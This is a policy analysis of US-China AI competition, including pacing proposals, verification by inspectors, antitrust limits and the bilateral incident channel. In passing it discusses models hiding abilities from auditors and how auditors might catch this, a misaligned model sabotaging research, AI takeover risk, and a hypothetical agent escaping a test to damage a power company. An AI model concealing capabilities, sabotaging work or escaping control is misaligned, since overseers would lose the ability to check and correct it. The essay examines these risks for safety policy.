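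The accusation also reveals little about state control. The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, a much weaker claim than saying it ordered the copying. A company short of chips has a strong commercial motive to copy a competitor. The House report goes further, warning that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

Chinese commentators had already dismissed a similar accusation that Anthropic made in February against three of the six companies. Several outlets called it "the thief crying thief", because Anthropic had trained its models on material from the internet without permission. The September advisory may have looked worse to Beijing, because it showed the NSA defending the commercial interests of American AI companies. It even advised them to share intelligence on suspected copying and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected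 copiers. These are sensible defences against theft, but they also make American companies look more like partners of a spy agency.

### Telling a safety partnership from a weapons programme

Close ties between a government and its AI companies are weak evidence of what a partnership is for, because weapons programmes and safety partnerships both need them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's partnership hides a weapons programme, then learns that government experts work inside the companies. If all weapons programmes and nine in ten safety partnerships have such ties, the official should raise the estimate only to 32 percent.

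An offer to admit outside inspectors would be far more informative. If, to use invented numbers, one in ten weapons programmes and seven in ten safety partnerships would make that offer, it should lower the official's estimate of the chance of a weapons programme from 30 percent to 6 percent. A refusal should raise it to 56 percent. A sign is useful when a weapons programme would find it hard to imitate.

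Publishing rules is the easiest way for a government to signal its intentions. The rules are most convincing when they contain details that outsiders can check, such as which AI abilities trigger a review and how long the review lasts. The US government has withheld its seven-page testing framework. China publishes its laws and plans, but its policy can change with little warning, as its tutoring companies learned.

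Outsiders would learn more from seeing a civilian agency run AI testing in the United States than in China. The US government could put CAISI in charge of testing and limit the NSA to giving advice, which would visibly separate safety from spying. China's Cyberspace Administration is not part of the army, but the Communist Party directs both, so Americans would learn less from seeing it in charge.

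Separate military contracts would help outsiders see which work is military. A company could give the armed forces their own version of a model, with its own staff and data centre, and publish the general terms. However, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of one underlying model, so military and civilian versions would still share abilities. China's procurement notices already show outsiders some of what its army wants. If the army stops publishing them because Congress reads them, Americans will have less evidence and will probably be more suspicious.

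Outside inspectors could check what matters most to a rival, such as how much computing power a training run used, whether safety tests took place and whether a bad result delayed a release. METR's staff already have access to Anthropic, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American nonprofit's findings. Inspectors would need to come from both China and the United States, or from countries that both governments trust, and companies would need to be sure that the inspectors were not stealing secrets.

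Even good inspectors could examine a developer's own computers and, with permission, its records of government use, but could not track the use of an open model on a military network with no internet connection. An inspection of DeepSeek might therefore show that the company had done nothing for the army, even if the army used its models every day.

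## Plans to slow development together, and the US-China dialogue

Companies or countries must agree to slow down before inspectors can confirm that they have. By the summer of 2026, many of the people building frontier AI wanted at least the option to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It said that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

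According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI had already paused its own model training that summer after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

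In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, the company's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026) described how companies and governments might divide the work. The leading developers would immediately agree on standards for monitoring their models, with or without government support. Congress would make safety requirements mandatory for the few companies at the frontier, so a careful company would have less reason to fear losing business to a careless one. Governments would develop common ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, and agree on when development should slow or stop.

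In May, OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member (The Express Tribune, 2026). Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) titled their piece *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That request is awkward because OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could slow the race by slowing itself.

Lehane did not say where the stopping point should be. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman has taken employees through three proposals that the industry has discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

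On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers promise not to cross shared capability limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that Pachocki would set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text (lower is better). On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8.

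Perplexity is harder to game than a public exam that companies can train for, but a perplexity limit would need very precise measurement, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08. Companies would have to use the same secret test text, and somebody would have to stop them from training on it. A developer can also make a model much more useful without improving its text prediction, for instance by giving it better tools or more time to reason, so the limit would need other tests alongside it.

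No agreement among the companies appears to have followed by early December, and September's White House accord sets no speed limit.

### Four ways to slow American companies

The most detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. It published *How to pace the US frontier* in August, about a week after the staff statement, and calls the ideas tentative. Under the plan, the US government would enforce the limits through auditors, who could be officials or independent experts. They would have extensive access to the companies, much like METR's staff at Anthropic.

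| Option | The limit | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones | Whether all chips are serving outside customers |
| Computing shares | At least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How each company uses its chips, and how capable its models are |
| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago | Which models researchers use, and for what |
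| Risk limit | For example, less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month | Outside experts' estimates of each company's risk |

The AI Futures Project would use the pause as a stopgap, then move to either computing shares or the rule on older models, and eventually to a risk limit.

Computing shares would let companies keep earning money from their existing models but leave only 5 percent of their chips for making new models more capable. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as another 5 percent of the chips would. A company that had been using half its chips for capabilities would then be doing that work at about a fifth of its former scale.

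Most of the risk reduction here comes from the customer share. In Gan's race model, a safety share alone left most of the risk in place, because companies could still race with the rest of their chips.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more powerful, because much research does both. AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be producing discoveries that its competitors could use. However, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on their best models because publishing the results could reveal how those models work. AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules were working.

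The customer share has a loophole too. A company could rent its chips to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data, and then buy the data. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

The rule on older models is meant to address a different danger, that AI will speed up its own development. The rule would slow companies a great deal if AI turned out to be very good at research, but only a little if it turned out to be poor at it. The public would also get new models before companies could use them for their own research. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its goals.

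### Putting a number on the risk

A risk limit would let companies move faster when they could show that doing so was safe. It would also reward measures other than slowing down, such as using a less efficient design that humans can monitor more easily. AI Futures Project thinks a risk limit would be the best system if governments could run it well.

In its worked example, a risk limit might still leave the world far from safe. Like Gan's model, the example assumes that a full-speed transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, in this case an irreversible AI takeover. AI Futures Project guesses that a risk limit could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a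 billion flight hours.

A monthly limit on risk has to become stricter as development slows, because the risk has longer to accumulate. If three companies each run an independent 1 percent risk every month, the total reaches 40 percent in about 17 months. If slowing development extended the transition to 30 months, the limit would have to be below 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40 percent, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.6 percent risk from a 1 percent one.

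That is a good reason to start with limits on things auditors can count. Computing shares also give officials less room to punish a company they dislike, because the same percentages apply to everyone. Companies have reason to worry about such punishment after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

AI Futures Project wants aggressive pacing to begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but all favour trying a moderate version immediately, partly so that officials and auditors can learn how to run it.

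### Would China slow down too?

American politicians' obvious objection to slowing down is that China would win. AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies depend on American progress, because they train their models on American models' answers and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped development. This implies that without new American work to copy, China would move at between a third and two-thirds of the American speed. At the midpoint, the United States could cut its speed by half without losing its lead.

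The year is a guess that AI Futures Project does not explain. One of its rules might also make copying easier. A company that must use 70 percent of its chips for customers will want more customers, and some of them may be collecting answers for a Chinese developer. Those answers could help China reach the American level but would help much less in passing it.

American companies can't reliably keep out a determined state, so if they sprint to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while rapidly improving security could give the United States a larger lead at the stage that matters most.

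If China got close anyway, AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again. This is the most worrying part of the plan because, in several race models, closely matched rivals take the fewest precautions, and American companies would be rejoining the race just as China caught up. The fallback would be safer if Washington used the year to seek an agreement with Beijing, which is what AI Futures Project prefers. It thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, whereas acting alone would gain about a year at most.

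China might also slow down by itself, because its leaders do not want an accident either. But they would have to believe the American slowdown was real. Published safety research would help, since Chinese scientists could read it for themselves.

### When competitors agree to slow down

American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow development. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like one. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

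Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction. The Court rejected the argument because a defence cannot rest on the claim that competition itself is harmful, and only Congress can make that exception.

An earlier antitrust case more closely resembles an agreement to slow AI development. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies settled and accepted a ban on such agreements. AI developers would be delaying a dangerous product rather than a protective one, but a court would still see rivals who had agreed not to improve their products.

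The law leaves room for other kinds of cooperation:

- Companies can share safety research. A 1984 law reduced the legal risk for research consortia such as Sematech, but it does not cover a promise to build less.
- Competitors can lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories took a similar route by appealing to the government.
- The Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Officials used this power for medical supplies in 2020.

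The Defense Production Act may be the quickest route, but if Washington used a defence law to coordinate its AI companies, Chinese officials might suspect an arms programme, especially after the Pentagon threatened to use the same law to take control of Claude. An ordinary act of Congress would be slower but much less alarming. It would also bind companies that refused to sign an agreement.

### Cheating and self-serving rules

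A company that breaks a pacing agreement while its rivals keep it can gain a lead, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described in July. Auditors make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of discovery, which also lowers the fine needed to deter it. Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a company, and the government cancels that gain if it discovers the run. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. With a 90 percent chance, a fine of about $1.1 billion would be enough.

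AI Futures Project suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if penalties were harsh, though it would prefer to have auditors as well. Companies could also cheat on the tests by training a model to hide its abilities. Auditors might catch this by training the model further on the test tasks to see whether hidden abilities emerge.

The companies that help write the rules may choose ones that suit them. A developer with a huge customer base could easily use 70 percent of its chips for customers, while a research company with few customers might have to leave chips idle. Percentage rules also favour larger companies, because 5 percent of two million chips equals the entire stock of a company with 100,000. By contrast, a shared capability limit works against the leader, which must stop while its rivals catch up.

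Lehane argues that public rules would reduce the companies' power, because the companies now mostly set their own rules. He would exempt startups and small developers. But OpenAI has been well placed to shape those public rules. The Institute for Security + Technology notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for federal law while Washington was still searching for an approach, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Congress could ask companies for evidence about what is technically possible and leave the choice of limits to people who don't own shares in those companies.

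### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

A joint slowdown would remove much of the fear of losing the lead, but the US and Chinese governments have not been discussing one. China announced an AI dialogue after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May, but the United States issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The Wire China cites American press reports that the planned topics for the dialogue were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

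Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington days later. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". Trump said this was also China's position, in a post quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

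At the summit, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet also said that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. In these documents the term covers AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. China confirmed the channel in its own statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

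Neither government explained when it would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

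The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. A channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

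Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader plan on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

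In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed dialogue with the United States but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress SI.

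Bessent gave more detail the next day in an interview reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" involving SI, then that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Under the second, narrower version, a drone could still choose its own target in a small clash. The new understanding goes further than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how the other could check compliance.

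It is also awkward for the Pentagon, which had punished Anthropic for insisting on a similar limit. Writing the broad version into American law would give Beijing a firmer commitment to rely on than a television interview.

The competition continued during the talks. Three days before the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. After the summit, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, AsiaOne reports. Officials in Beijing could easily conclude that Washington wanted protection from accidents while still trying to win the AI race.

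Neither government appears to have published a text on the guardrails or the military understanding by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What companies could contribute to the talks

The two governments know much less about frontier models than the developers do, so a useful dialogue depends on each government's arrangements with its own developers. In the United States, CAISI and other agencies could share what they learn from testing, and companies could report incidents to the government, which would decide what to pass on. China's Cyberspace Administration could share lessons from its security assessments, but these focus on forbidden political content, so many are irrelevant to American officials.

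Some information would help both countries without giving either much of an advantage.

| Subject | What they could share | What they would probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Which dangers the tests cover, and how to catch a model that hides its abilities | Exact scores and classified hacking tests |
| Serious incidents | When it began, which systems it affected and how to stop it | Security flaws that spies could still use |
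| Large training runs | The date and approximate size | Model weights and new algorithms |
| Military AI | Written rules on human control | Operations and the models on secret networks |

Even testing methods could be hard to share, since the US government keeps its testing framework secret from the public. Officials would have to separate general methods from the NSA's secret hacking tests before they could share anything useful with China. They might start with tests for loss of control, since neither country gains from a model that its own developer cannot stop.

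Companies are beginning to build the reporting systems that an incident channel needs. Lehane says OpenAI is developing a framework for reporting serious cases in which its models act against human intentions. He also wants the law to require a prompt warning to any organisation whose security a company's model has breached without permission. If the victim were a Chinese hospital, that warning could also go through the new channel.

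If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and began damaging computers at a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an NSA attack. A warning within minutes, with instructions for blocking the agent, could prevent retaliation. But an intelligence agency could blame a real attack on a runaway agent, so China would want evidence. Outside assessors working at the company could preserve the test's records and confirm that it had taken place, which would be more convincing than an official's word.

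Companies will hesitate to report if a warning exposes them to lawsuits or reveals their secrets to a competitor. Governments may hesitate too, because an incident report reveals which of their systems are weak. A law could bar the use of a prompt and honest report as the only evidence against a company, while leaving the company liable for the harm. The two governments could also practise with invented incidents, which would test whether anyone answers the line but wouldn't reveal a real weakness.
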